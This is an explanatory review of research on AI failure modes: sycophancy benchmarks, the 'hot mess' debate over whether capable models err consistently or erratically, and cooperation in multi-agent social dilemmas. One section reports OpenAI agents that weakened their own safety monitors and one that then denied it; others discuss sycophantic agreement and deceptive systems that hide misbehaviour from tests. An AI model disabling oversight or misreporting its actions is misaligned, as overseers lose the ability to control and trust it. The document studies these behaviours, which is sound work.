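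Bhattacharjee and colleagues counted agreement only when the user's claim called for correction or doubt. Across 14 models, placing a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before the question raised the rate of such agreement by 7 percentage points on average. The increase was 21.4 points for GPT-4o Mini but only 0.3 for Claude 4.6 Opus. A profile of somebody else made little difference. The profiles described invented people, so the experiment measures how sensitive the models are to such information, not how often they flatter real users.

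Researchers do not agree on what should count as sycophancy. In *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) surveyed 106 experts, and 94 per cent called sycophancy a significant problem in current AI systems. But the experts disagreed considerably in rating 24 specific behaviours. On average, they considered unwarranted praise clearly sycophantic but were close to neutral about a deferential tone. Of the 70 papers Ye and colleagues reviewed, 44 studied open agreement with checkable errors, and only one studied whether models quietly lower their standards for a user.

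These differences can reverse a ranking of models. Ye and colleagues note that Gemini was the most sycophantic model tested on a benchmark of factual pushback, but the least sycophantic on a benchmark of social advice. They also note that GPT-5 remained substantially sycophantic on the advice benchmark after OpenAI had reported changes to reduce the problem. We therefore can't use GPT-5's 4 per cent result on false expert claims to predict how it would respond to someone describing a quarrel with their sister.

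### Whether newer models flatter more subtly

Some users suspect that capable models still flatter, but more skillfully. Goedecke argues in *Advanced AI sycophancy* that clever people dislike open praise but enjoy an objection they can easily answer, and that newer models supply such objections. As evidence, he describes a model that recommended reordering the arguments in drafts and then, in a new conversation, recommended changing them back. A simpler explanation is that the model did not consistently favor either order and suggested changes because it had been asked for feedback.

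*This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (Parikh, 2026) provides better evidence on a related question. It covers 106 models, including Claude Fable 5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, with the last results from October 2026. Each model answered yes-or-no questions about 20 personal decisions, such as what to name a cat. Parikh tested both options in every decision, so a model's own preference for one option cancels out.

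Changing the question "Is Luna the better choice?" to "Luna is the better choice, right?" made GPT-3.5 Turbo 4 points more likely to say yes and GPT-6.1 Sol 28 points less likely. The effect also went from +7 points in Claude 3 Haiku to −39 in Claude Sonnet 5.5. Five of the six model families moved in this direction, all except DeepSeek. Based on this wording alone, newer models seem to have learned to resist users who seek agreement.

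But when the user said "I've settled on Luna. Is it the better choice?", agreement rose by an average of 24 points, and rose in 105 of the 106 models. GPT-5.6-Luna was 28 points less likely to agree after "right?" and 48 points more likely to agree after "I've settled on it". Models were also about 27 points more likely to agree with "maybe?" than with "right?". Both "I've settled on it" and "maybe?" reveal what the user prefers, so a model that discounted users' preferences in general should have resisted them too. The newer models therefore appear to resist the "right?" phrasing in particular.

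The trend across generations also depends on the baseline. When Parikh used "Should I go with Luna?" as the baseline, both old and new models were less likely to agree after "right?", and release date no longer predicted the size of the effect. It is also not obviously wrong to support someone who has already chosen a name for their cat.

These results support part of Goedecke's suspicion, since a model can resist an obvious request for approval and still go along with a subtler one. They do not show that the subtler kind of agreement is new, because older models also agreed more when users stated their choice plainly. Yes-or-no answers also cannot show whether a model picks objections that are easy to answer. A more direct test would be to give a model the same flawed essay twice, once as the user's own work and once as a stranger's, and check whether its most serious criticism appears only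 when the essay is called a stranger's.

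## Whether more capable models fail consistently or erratically

Anchoring and sycophancy are consistent failures, since an anchor or a user's opinion shifts the answer in a predictable direction. People also fail erratically. For example, someone joins a gym in January, cancels in March and rejoins the next January, and no single goal explains the sequence. Which kind of failure remains as AI improves matters for safety, because a system that always errs in the same direction can move far towards the wrong result, while erratic errors partly cancel out.

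The best-known fear about superintelligence, meaning AI far more intelligent than any person or institution, rests on the assumption that it would pursue its goals consistently. In the usual illustration, a paperclip company tells such a system to make as many paperclips as it can, and the system pursues this goal so single-mindedly that it overthrows governments and covers the planet in factories. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, then a researcher at Google Brain, questioned the assumption in a 2023 blog post, *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*. He pointed out that humans seem to be the most intelligent creatures on Earth, yet they pursue inconsistent goals and constantly sabotage themselves. When the language models of the time misbehaved, they almost never seemed to be pursuing some other clear goal. Their behavior depended on small details of the prompt's wording or on the random seed.

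He proposed that more intelligent agents tend to behave less coherently. Pursuing only one goal is a very strong constraint, and he expected it to become harder to satisfy as a system becomes more intelligent and therefore more complex. An incoherent AI system could still do harm, but the harm would look more like an industrial accident than a takeover.

### A survey of sixty animals, people, institutions and machines

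To test the idea, Sohl-Dickstein recruited 14 scientists he knew, most of whom had done research in both neuroscience and machine learning. Four of them each listed entries from one category: machine learning models, non-human organisms, well-known people, or institutions such as companies and governments. Five then sorted all 60 entries by intelligence, and six sorted them by coherence. Nobody sorted by both, and Sohl-Dickstein did not tell them his hypothesis.

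The entries that ranked higher for intelligence tended to rank lower for coherence. This held separately for living creatures, institutions and machine learning models. The raters considered the machine learning models far less coherent than living creatures they judged equally intelligent.

Sohl-Dickstein called this a pilot study because it collected subjective opinions from a few people with similar backgrounds. The raters largely agreed about intelligence but differed widely about coherence, so they may have understood the question in different ways. Intelligent behaviour may also seem less coherent than it is. A crow might be as consistent as a sea anemone, but people understand fewer of the crow's actions. The trend could reverse at some level of intelligence if a system became able to examine its own behaviour and make it more consistent.

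His most important caveat is that a less coherent system can still be more effective. He suggests that a system's effectiveness is roughly its total capability multiplied by the fraction it applies coherently. If capability rises from 10 to 100 while the coherent fraction falls from 0.8 to 0.4, effectiveness rises from 8 to 40. *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, an early response on the Effective Altruism Forum, called his arguments reasonable but too weak to support his conclusions.

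### Splitting error into bias and variance

Three years later, Sohl-Dickstein and four co-authors replaced opinions with measurements. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, gave models the same task many times and split the resulting error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the correct one. Variance is the average squared distance between the individual answers and their own average. The share of the error that comes from variance is the error incoherence:

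error incoherence = variance / error

A score of 0 means that the model makes the same mistake every time, such as giving the same wrong estimate of a 100 kg weight in all four tries. A score of 1 means that its answers scatter around the right one, such as four estimates that fall on both sides of 100 kg.

| | Answers | Average | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
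| Model A | 109, 111, 109, 111 | 110 | 100 | 1 | 101 | 0.01 |
| Model B | 91, 111, 91, 111 | 101 | 1 | 100 | 101 | 0.99 |

The two models are equally inaccurate, but A's errors are mostly consistent, while B's mostly vary from one attempt to the next. The score measures only the share of the error that comes from this variation, so B would still score 0.99 if both the consistent and the varying parts of its error shrank a thousandfold.

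For multiple-choice questions, each answer becomes a list of probabilities, one for each option, and a similar formula measures how far these lists lie from the correct one and from their own average. Hägele and colleagues used MMLU, a general knowledge benchmark, and GPQA, a set of difficult graduate-level science questions. They also used SWE-Bench, in which an agent repairs real software and tests check the result, and a set of safety questions, such as how a model would respond to being disconnected. The main models were Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Qwen3, all current in summer 2025. Each attempted every task at least 30 times.

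### Longer reasoning and larger models

Error incoherence was higher when the models reasoned for longer or took more actions, on every task and in all of these models. In an extreme case, *The Hot Mess of AI* shows Claude Sonnet 4 switching between two answers in almost every sample when asked a question about being disconnected.

Models reason longer on harder questions, so length might only be a sign of difficulty. Hägele and colleagues therefore compared attempts at the same question. Attempts longer than the model's median for that question were about as accurate as shorter ones, but their errors were much less consistent. On some other tasks, accuracy does fall with longer reasoning. By contrast, when the experimenters raised the limit on how long a model could think, accuracy improved and error incoherence fell slightly in every model except Claude Sonnet 4.

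The results for model size were mixed. Hägele and colleagues grouped MMLU questions by how long the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 reasoned about them, then tested several sizes of the model on each group. Larger models were more accurate in every group. On the easy questions, their remaining errors were also more consistent. On the hardest questions, variance fell more slowly than bias as model size increased, so error incoherence rose. To use invented numbers, if bias² falls from 40 to 10 and variance from 20 to 10, total error drops by two thirds while error incoherence rises from 0.33 to 0.50. Error incoherence on the hardest MMLU questions also rose with size for Google's Gemma 3 models, but not for Meta's Llama 3 models. For Qwen3, reasoning length predicted error incoherence better than model size did.

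Hägele and colleagues also trained small models, with between about 47,000 and 5 million parameters, to imitate an optimiser, a procedure that repeatedly adjusts some numbers to make a score as low as possible. Here the score depended on four numbers and was shaped like a lopsided bowl, and the optimiser moved downhill in steps of fixed length. The models learned from thousands of these descents to predict the next step. Each model then took 2,048 steps from each of 4,096 starting points, using only its own predictions.

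Here, bias is the distance from the average finishing point to the bottom of the bowl, and variance is how widely the finishing points scatter. As models grew larger, bias fell much faster than variance, so variance made up a larger share of the remaining error. Hägele and colleagues take this to mean that models learn the correct target sooner than they learn to reach it reliably.

### Averaging and its limits

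When a task can be repeated, averaging the answers reduces erratic errors. Hägele and colleagues averaged up to 32 of o4-mini's answers to each GPQA question. Variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers averaged, while bias stayed the same. In the two-model example, averaging 32 answers would cut Model B's error from 101 to about 4 but leave Model A's at about 100.

Averaging over many attempts works for answers but seldom for actions. If an agent deletes a customer's files in one attempt, averaging it with 31 attempts that kept them does not undo the deletion. Small errors also tend to build up over a long series of actions unless something corrects them, which is one reason Hägele and colleagues give for expecting incoherence on long tasks.

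Averaging cannot correct a mistaken training objective either. *The Hot Mess of AI* divides bias into the gap between what a model does and what its training rewarded, and the gap between what its training rewarded and what the developers intended. The second gap was probably negligible in these experiments because the tasks had clear right answers. Where it is not negligible, Hägele and colleagues worry that it will make up most of the error as models improve and other errors disappear. If raters prefer agreeable answers, for example, training on human approval creates such a gap, and a more capable model might then flatter people more reliably.

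### What a high score means

RobertM's *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, criticizes Hägele and colleagues' measure of incoherence and the conclusions they drew from it. RobertM imagines a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. The model is almost perfect, but it counts as extremely incoherent because nearly all of its error is variance. By the same measure, a broken model that gives the same answer to every question counts as perfectly coherent. RobertM sees no reason why a high incoherence score should reassure anyone that a powerful system will not pursue goals contrary to theirs.

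On multiple-choice questions, accurate models get high error incoherence scores almost automatically. Suppose a model picks the right option 99 times in 100 and one particular wrong option the other time. Measured by squared distances between the lists of probabilities, its bias² is 0.0002 and its variance is 0.0198, so its error incoherence is 0.99. Yet whenever the model is wrong, it picks the same wrong option. For a model that is usually right, a high score may show only that its failures are rare.

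In a reply under RobertM's post, one of the paper's authors accepted the description of the almost perfect model but thought it a much better position. If such a model pursued an unintended goal, it would not do so consistently across copies or over time, which would make a long plan harder to carry out. This is less reassuring if a single action could do serious damage.

RobertM also objects that the paper assumes there are no deceptive systems, which behave well while people are measuring them. The author replied that a deceptive system would consistently cause the same unwanted outcome, so its failures would count as bias. That is true if the tests include times when it misbehaves. If it hides its aims throughout the tests, there is no error to divide into parts. If it sabotages its work once in 100 attempts, always in the same way, it gets the same 0.99 as the model that makes a rare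 honest mistake. Another commenter noted that varying one's behaviour can be the best strategy, as in many games.

### Whether larger models really fail more erratically

The paper's abstract emphasises that larger models were more incoherent "in several settings". RobertM calls this selective, because in most experiments coherence stayed the same or increased with size. Gemma 3 became more coherent with size on four of the five groups of questions and slightly less coherent on the hardest. RobertM first wrote that coherence increased in almost every experiment, but softened this claim after a commenter, David Johnston, challenged it.

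The author responded that two of three settings showed a clear rise in error incoherence with intelligence and only one was mixed. But the two clear cases are the 2023 survey and the models that imitated an optimiser. The mixed one is the comparison of real language models of different sizes, which is the most relevant to how future language models will fail. The survey is particularly weak support because its question about coherence covered both how well a single goal explains an entity's behaviour and how much the entity undermines itself. A commenter on LessWrong pointed out that a system can have complicated goals without working against itself. Google pursues far more goals than a thermostat, so it would rank lower on the first measure even if it pursued every one well.

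RobertM gives the optimiser experiment almost no weight either. The smaller models missed the bottom of the bowl because they could not follow the path, not because they were pursuing a different goal. The formula counts both kinds of failure as bias, but only an unwanted goal resembles the paperclip scenario.

Johnston thought the experiment was still relevant. One theory of why advanced AI might be dangerous is that a system's competence will carry over to new situations more readily than the goals its developers intended, so it will competently pursue the wrong thing. Johnston's example is an AI player that learned to run to the right in a video game instead of collecting the coin. If models generally learned how to pursue goals before they learned which goals to pursue, their errors should be consistent. Erratic errors are therefore evidence against the theory, though Johnston considered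 that evidence extremely weak. That assessment seems fair for the optimiser experiment, in which the models saw only examples of walks towards the correct target and had no opportunity to learn a different goal that fitted the same examples.

The two sides also disagreed about whether training naturally produces coherent systems. Hägele and colleagues argue that systems which steadily pursue one objective make up a vanishingly small part of all possible systems. RobertM answered with a passage in which Claude Opus 4.5 points out that the same is true of systems that produce grammatical English, and developers have managed to build those. The author agreed and said the point was that developers have to work for every useful property, including coherence. RobertM had already responded to this argument by noting that AI companies are working hard on systems that can solve difficult problems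 over long periods. The author thinks this work reduces the total amount of error without particularly favouring either consistent or erratic errors.

### What the authors changed

In a first reply, the authors conceded that the word "coherence" had caused confusion. They had measured only whether a model's errors are consistent from one attempt to the next, not how many errors it makes or whether its errors within a single attempt are related. They also conceded that some of the writing overstated what the results imply for alignment, especially for superintelligence.

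By July 2026, a revised version of the blog post reflected some of this. It changed the description of the results from "evidence" that future failures may look like industrial accidents to "a piece of evidence". The heading of its second finding now describes the relationship between intelligence and error incoherence as inconsistent. The claim that scale "doesn't imply supercoherence" became a narrower one about errors, and a paragraph on the limits of the method, which needs tasks with well-defined correct outcomes, replaced one on the dangers of unpredictable AI. The paper's abstract, as listed for the ICLR conference, called the measure "incoherence", and the revised abstract calls it "error-incoherence". The revised abstract still predicts that future AI will be less likely to pursue a misaligned goal consistently.

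### Another explanation for the effect of length

RobertM did not dispute that errors become less consistent on longer tasks, which Hägele and colleagues call their most robust finding. The cause is less certain. Comparing long and short attempts at the same question removes differences in difficulty between questions, but the answer options could also explain the result. On many questions, a short argument can make only one or two options look plausible, while a long argument can be found for any of them. A chemistry question might have one obvious wrong answer that anyone in a hurry would choose, and three others that a page of calculation could reach. Long attempts would then vary more than short ones, whichever model or person made them.

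If this is right, the pattern reflects the questions at least as much as the models, and it does not show that lengthy reasoning makes a model erratic. The experiment with thinking limits supports the same caution, since it is the only case in which Hägele and colleagues directly increased the amount of reasoning, and error incoherence mostly fell.

A long task would tend to produce inconsistent errors whether its length or something else about it is responsible, so the cause may not matter to someone who only wants to predict failures. A developer deciding whether to limit how long a model thinks does need to know the cause, and these results give little reason to set a limit.

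### Easy questions and the leading models of late 2026

The models that Hägele and colleagues tested are now well behind the best. In November, Google researchers published more recent evidence in *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026). They tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy. One question shows a group of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The questions come in families of four, with an original and three close variants in each.

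The five best models answered 96 to 98 per cent of the questions correctly on a single try. When Kelly and colleagues required consistent success across repeated tries and the variants in a family, the average fell to 85.8 per cent. Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest, at 92.4 per cent. Yet the top five scored 100 per cent when one success per family was enough, so they had some ability at each kind of task but did not always use it. This looks more like the hot mess than like steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

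Part of the drop is arithmetic. If a model is right 97 per cent of the time and its errors are independent, it answers four questions in a row correctly 89 per cent of the time and sixteen in a row 61 per cent of the time. The exam also overstates how often models fail on easy questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five earlier models got it wrong at least once in four attempts.

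Some failures on the exam are also consistent rather than erratic, in the sense that Hägele and colleagues use. A model might always miscount the mugs in one picture and always count them correctly in the three variants. It would fail the family, but it would make the same error every time the first picture was repeated. Failures on the exam can therefore reflect both random variation between attempts and a steady sensitivity to small changes in the question.

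Visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less there than on text. In *HumanSightBench* (2026), another test of vision, eight models had three tries at each of 2,876 items, and all eight failed 16 per cent of the items every time. This count came before the benchmark added GPT-6 Astra. Accuracy on one counting ability ranged from 4.6 to 27.5 per cent. These failures show a lack of ability that repetition does not fix. They need not have low error incoherence, because a model can give a different wrong answer on each try. They fit neither the paperclip scenario nor the hot mess. Nothing about them suggests a hidden goal, which illustrates RobertM's point that consistent error is different from unwanted intent.

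### Agents that weakened their own monitoring

OpenAI's disclosures of October 2026 are harder to classify. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reports that during two internal coding jobs, one agent running on GPT-6.1 Sol and another on GPT-6 Astra weakened the systems OpenAI uses to detect misbehaviour, and that the Astra agent then denied it. According to The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), both agents considered whether to keep the safeguards but interpreted routine instructions as permission to weaken them.

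*Agents turned off alerts, weakened system that flags AI misbehavior* (Ghaffary, 2026) reports that OpenAI is assessing whether its models tend to avoid being monitored. Such a tendency would fit the older fear that a capable system would steadily pursue a goal nobody gave it. The denial may reflect this tendency, but an agent can also give a false account of its work because it is confused, and the published facts do not show which happened.

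OpenAI also raised the possibility of "benign" over-persistence, in which the agent tries too hard to finish the job. This too would be a consistent fault, but with a different cause. If training rewards finished tasks and does not sufficiently penalise damage to safeguards, a model can learn to treat a safeguard as another obstacle, even without any wish to escape control. Hägele and colleagues expect this kind of mistaken training objective to matter more as models improve.

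A third reading, the hot mess, is that the agents misunderstood instructions they would have understood on most other attempts. This has some support, because OpenAI has found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs, and an agent that forgets a restriction can violate it without intending to. However, OpenAI has also seen several other agents launch software with monitoring switched off, which makes an isolated slip less likely. The company said it did not yet have a satisfying explanation.

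Two incidents involving different models and jobs cannot show which reading is right. Repeating each job many times from the same starting point would help. If the agent weakened its monitoring in 28 of 30 repeats, the fault would be systematic. Changing the instructions or the reward could then show whether the agent was avoiding oversight or just hurrying to finish. If it weakened its monitoring only once, the failure would look erratic, but so would a rare deliberate act.

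Rare failures are also easy to miss. Sohl-Dickstein expected incoherence, unlike a hidden goal, to be obvious at every stage of development. That is plausible for a model that fails often, but an agent that weakens its monitoring in one of every 100 attempts on average would have only about a 26 per cent chance of doing so even once in a test of 30 attempts.

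## Selfish choices in groups of AI agents

A group of agents can do badly even when none of them makes a mistake, as the ten crews do on their lake. Economists study such situations with the public goods game. Four players start with 100 points each, and each secretly decides whether to put the points into a shared project or keep them. The organiser doubles everything in the project and splits it equally among all four players, including any who put in nothing. A player's final score depends on their own choice and how many others contribute.

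| Other players who contribute | Score for contributing | Score for keeping |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 100 |
| 1 | 100 | 150 |
| 2 | 150 | 200 |
| 3 | 200 | 250 |

In every row, a player earns 50 more by keeping the points, because a contribution of 100 becomes 200 but only a quarter of that comes back to the contributor. Yet if all four players contribute, each finishes with 200, compared with 100 if they all keep their points. With two players, this choice is a form of the prisoner's dilemma.

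In other social dilemmas, players draw on a shared stock instead of contributing to one. GovSim, a simulation published by Giorgio Piatti and colleagues in 2024, put language models in charge of such a stock. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that smaller models consistently used it up. That result suggested that cooperation might improve with capability, but experiments on reasoning models soon suggested the opposite.

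### Models that reason before they choose

In 2012 David Rand and two colleagues reported that people who decided quickly in a public goods game contributed more than people who took their time. They concluded that people may cooperate by intuition and then decide against it when they think it over. Li and Shirado looked for the same pattern in AI in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025). They gave eight models the four-player game above, 100 times each, and counted how often each model contributed.

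| Developer and models | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: GPT-4o and o1 | 96 | 20 |
| Google: Gemini 2.0 Flash and its Thinking version | 100 | 2 |
| DeepSeek: V3 and R1 | 23 | 0 |
| Anthropic: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking off and on | 99 | 93 |

The reasoning model contributed less in every pair. But the difference was just 6 points in the Claude pair, the only one that compares the same model with thinking on and off.

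Li and Shirado also prompted GPT-4o to reason before answering. Its contribution rate fell from 96 per cent to 33 per cent when it worked through 15 steps first. GPT-4o wrote the steps itself, and in one example the last step was to consider uncertainty and "ensure self-interest", an aim that was not in the question. In another test, the model answered and was then told to reflect on its response, consider the outcomes and respond again. This cut contributions by 58 per cent. However, assistants often abandon even correct answers when a user questions them. Since GPT-4o almost always contributed at first, any general tendency to change its answer would have looked like growing selfishness.

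The human finding has not held up well either. *Registered replication report*, a 2017 attempt to repeat the 2012 experiment, found a gap only among participants who had kept to the time limits. Dropping those who missed the limits can leave different kinds of people in the two groups, so the report concludes that its results are consistent with no causal effect of time pressure. *A dual-process approach to cooperative decision-making under uncertainty* describes an analysis of many experiments, which did find more cooperation from intuition, but only in games where keeping the money always pays best. An experiment in *Contextualised strong reciprocity explains selfless cooperation despite selfish intuitions* found slightly lower contributions under time pressure. It is therefore not safe to say that language models inherited any effect of reasoning on cooperation from people.

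Li and Shirado then had groups of four play ten rounds together. Groups made up entirely of GPT-4o kept contributing almost every time, while groups of o1 contributed about 20 per cent of the time. The reported earnings differ by a factor of about five, with 3,932 points for the GPT-4o groups and 740 for the o1 groups. These figures seem to include only what contributing added to the group's total, which could be at most 4,000. With the starting points included, a GPT-4o player would have finished with about 1,980 points, roughly two thirds more than an o1 player's total of about 1,185.

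In groups of two GPT-4o and two o1 players, GPT-4o started by contributing 95 per cent of the time and o1 20 per cent. GPT-4o then contributed less and o1 more, until the group's overall contribution rate fell below 50 per cent. The o1 players earned more than their GPT-4o partners, but groups with more o1 players earned less overall. Choosing which model to send into such a group is also a social dilemma, since each user earns more by sending o1 but all of them would earn more if everyone sent GPT-4o.

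### Agents that can punish or reward one another

People often sustain cooperation by punishing those who do not contribute. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues gave language models that option in early 2025. Seven agents played 15 rounds. Each agent received 20 tokens per round, and the organiser multiplied contributions by 1.6. Before each round, every agent chose between a group that allowed sanctions and one that did not. In the group with sanctions, an agent could spend a token to give another member one token or take three away. Each agent would earn 52 tokens per round if everyone cooperated fully and 40 if no one contributed.

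Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues sorted the models into four types by how their contributions changed:

- GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-3.3-70B, none of them reasoning models, reached high contributions and kept them up.
- The reasoning model o1-mini contributed less and less until it gave nothing.
- At low and medium reasoning effort, o3-mini stayed near a fixed amount of about 10 tokens whatever the others did.
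- Two others, o1-preview and o3-mini at high effort, swung between contributing and withholding.

Llama contributed 18.7 tokens on average, about the same as the 18.3 in the human experiment that inspired the design. But every model rewarded more often than it punished, while people did the opposite.

This study comes closest to varying reasoning alone when it compares o3-mini at three reasoning-effort settings, and the results do not fit its title. Average contributions rose with effort, from 9.3 tokens to 11.1 and then 12.6. But earnings fell from 43.7 tokens per round to 41.5 and then 37.0. The last figure is less than the agents would have earned if nobody had contributed. Punishment probably explains the loss, because each punishment costs the group four tokens in total and the ratio of punishments to rewards rose from 0.22 to 0.88. The high-effort result comes from a single run, so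 it may not be typical.

### Whether withholding is a mistake

Neither experiment gave the models a goal. GPT-4o shared its points 96 times in 100, which is a mistake if the goal is to get as many points as possible from a single round, and o1 kept its points 80 times in 100, which is a mistake if the goal is for the group to do well. Reasoning may simply have made models more likely to give the answer in a game theory textbook.

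Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, removed the ambiguity by telling each model to maximise its own points. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Qwen3-30B, GPT-4o, and Gemini 3 Flash in four one-round social dilemmas, running Gemini with and without reasoning. All the newer models chose selfishly almost every time, and Gemini did so whether it reasoned or not. Only GPT-4o, from 2024, cooperated in about half of its choices, though it withheld about 80 per cent of the time in the public goods game. Reasoning therefore makes little difference to a recent model once the goal is explicit. Tewolde and colleagues speculate that developers now train all their models on written reasoning, including those that answer immediately.

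Users often want an agent to put their interests first. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who shares their banking details with an agent and does not want it to accept a bad deal just because the other side asked nicely. An agent that cooperates unconditionally would represent its user poorly, and other agents could exploit it.

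Withholding information is harder to justify when an agent loses nothing by sharing it. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) describes an experiment in which ten agents each held pieces of information that the others needed to finish their tasks. Agents could send a piece without penalty and keep a copy, and all were instructed to maximise the group's total revenue. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 79 per cent of the best possible result, o3-mini 50 per cent and o3, the more capable of the two OpenAI models, 17 per cent. Across eight models from 2025, a capability ranking did not predict the results (r = 0.16), though eight models are too few to rule out a moderate relationship.

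To find out why groups failed, Yadav and colleagues automated one half of the exchange at a time. When software answered every request, o3 and o3-mini both passed 90 per cent of the best result, so they could do the tasks. When software made all the requests and the models only answered, o3 reached 15 per cent and o3-mini 17 per cent. Both models largely failed to share, so the large gap between them in the main experiment is weak evidence that o3 is more selfish. A small bonus for sharing helped the models that withheld. Since the instructions already set group success as the goal, the need for a bonus suggests a real failure, unlike selfish play that a user has requested in a game.

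### Habit or response to incentives

A model may contribute to a shared pool without weighing the group's interests. Huynh, Pham and colleagues tested this in *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (October 2026) with a collective-risk dilemma, a game modelled on climate change. Six players start with 40 units each and pay 0, 2 or 4 into a pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool reaches 120 units, everyone keeps what they have left. Otherwise, a catastrophe destroys all their savings with a probability they know in advance.

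An equal share of the target is 20 units. If everyone pays that share, each player keeps 20 units. If nobody pays, each keeps an average of 4 units when the risk is 90 per cent and 36 when it is 10 per cent. The group does best by paying only if the risk is above one half, and at zero risk paying benefits nobody.

The experimenters had copies of the same model play together. This table gives the average amount each player paid, first with the original instructions and then with a version that told players to care only about their own cash.

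| Model | No risk, original wording | No risk, selfish goal | 10% risk, selfish goal | 90% risk, selfish goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |

Under the original wording, four of the five models paid even when the risk was zero, and four paid roughly an equal share at every positive risk. Human groups in the original version of the game reached the target half the time at 90 per cent risk and never at 10 per cent. Extreme caution could explain a model paying at 10 per cent risk, but not at zero. The original wording said that the group "must" reach the target, which pushed players towards paying, but neutral wording changed little. Stating the selfish goal stopped most of the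 wasted payments at zero risk, but only GPT-5.6 Luna then paid little at low risk and a full share at high risk.

When asked separately, some of the models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-5.6 Luna) mostly identified which plan paid more at each level of risk, but they kept paying the same amount. Huynh and colleagues also paired each model with five scripted players who followed fixed rules. The models played perfectly in 186 of 1,000 games, and in all 186 the best play happened to be an equal share.

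A habit like this can help a group until one member has a different habit. Groups of six Gemini models always reached the target when the risk was above zero, but they contributed exactly the amount needed. Qwen3-235B usually contributed its share for nine rounds and nothing in the tenth. When one Qwen3-235B replaced a Gemini model, the group reached the target in only 11 of 30 games.

Group averages can hide such habits. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues, June 2026) repeated a large human experiment with nine open-weight models. In each round, 625 players on a grid each chose whether to cooperate with their four neighbours. Levels of cooperation varied widely between models. Llama 4 came closest to the human average and also reproduced the early fall in cooperation and its later levelling off.

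The Llama agents differed from one another much less than people did. People on the grid cooperated in 37 per cent of rounds on average, with a standard deviation of 17 points between players. The simulated players averaged 29 per cent, with a standard deviation of 7 points. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues had picked Llama 4 because its average was close to the human one, so the similarity in averages is less impressive than it looks. The agents also responded differently from people to what their neighbours had just done. A rule that keeps people cooperating may not work on agents that make choices differently.

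### Large groups and the imitation of success

Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, studied much larger groups by having models write their strategies in advance. Each model described a strategy in words and then turned it into a program that chose each move based on the game's history. The models wrote some strategies from prompts for a collective attitude and others from prompts for a selfish one. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini, all on low reasoning effort, wrote a total of 9,216 programs for three games: a public goods game, a collective-risk dilemma and a shared stock that players could exhaust.

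One test mixed selfish and collective programs written by the same model in groups of 4 to 256. Groups earned less as the share of selfish programs grew, but the size of the drop varied by model. In the public goods game, groups of selfish Gemini programs still did fairly well, while groups with mostly selfish GPT programs earned close to the minimum. In the shared stock game, Gemini's programs did well in groups of four, but in groups of 64 even its collective programs achieved only half of the possible welfare.

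A second simulation let users copy one another. Each of 512 users began with one of the three models and one of the two attitudes. After every set of games, each user compared earnings with another user chosen at random, and was more likely to switch to that user's model and attitude if the other user had earned more. The table shows the results after 2,000 rounds of copying. Welfare is scaled so that 0 is the worst possible total for the group and 100 is the best.

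| Game | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 | Users with collective attitude, groups of 4 | Users with collective attitude, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 65 | 4 | 40% | 11% |
| Collective risk | 57 | 23 | 18% | 9% |
| Shared stock | 91 | 15 | 56% | 19% |

The rules of the game explain part of the effect of group size. Willis and colleagues kept the multiplier at 2 in the public goods game, so a contributor gets back half of its contribution in a group of four but only about 3 per cent in a group of 64. Chance also matters, because some groups of four happen to consist entirely of collective programs, which earn a lot and attract imitators. This almost never happens in groups of 64. Welfare could collapse without any model becoming more selfish, because users abandoned the collective attitude when it earned less.

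Huynh and colleagues ran a similar simulation and found that a larger population could favour cooperation. The results are compatible because Huynh and colleagues kept each group at six players and enlarged only the pool they were drawn from. When the whole population is one group, whoever contributes least always earns more than the rest, even if the group fails. In that case, selection favoured Qwen3-235B. When 30 agents are spread over many groups, a model that causes its own groups to fail can earn less than one whose groups succeed. Selection then favoured Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite at moderate and high risk.

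### Whether capable agents could bargain their way out

The players in these games cannot use the usual remedies of negotiating, signing contracts or choosing their partners, although those in Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' game can punish each other. A selfish agent that reasons well has a motive to change the rules if it can, just as the fishing crews would gain from an enforceable limit. Suppose the four players in the public goods game can sign a contract under which anyone who keeps their points gives 20 to each of the other three. A player who keeps their points still gains 50 but now loses 60, so contributing is the better choice whatever the others do.

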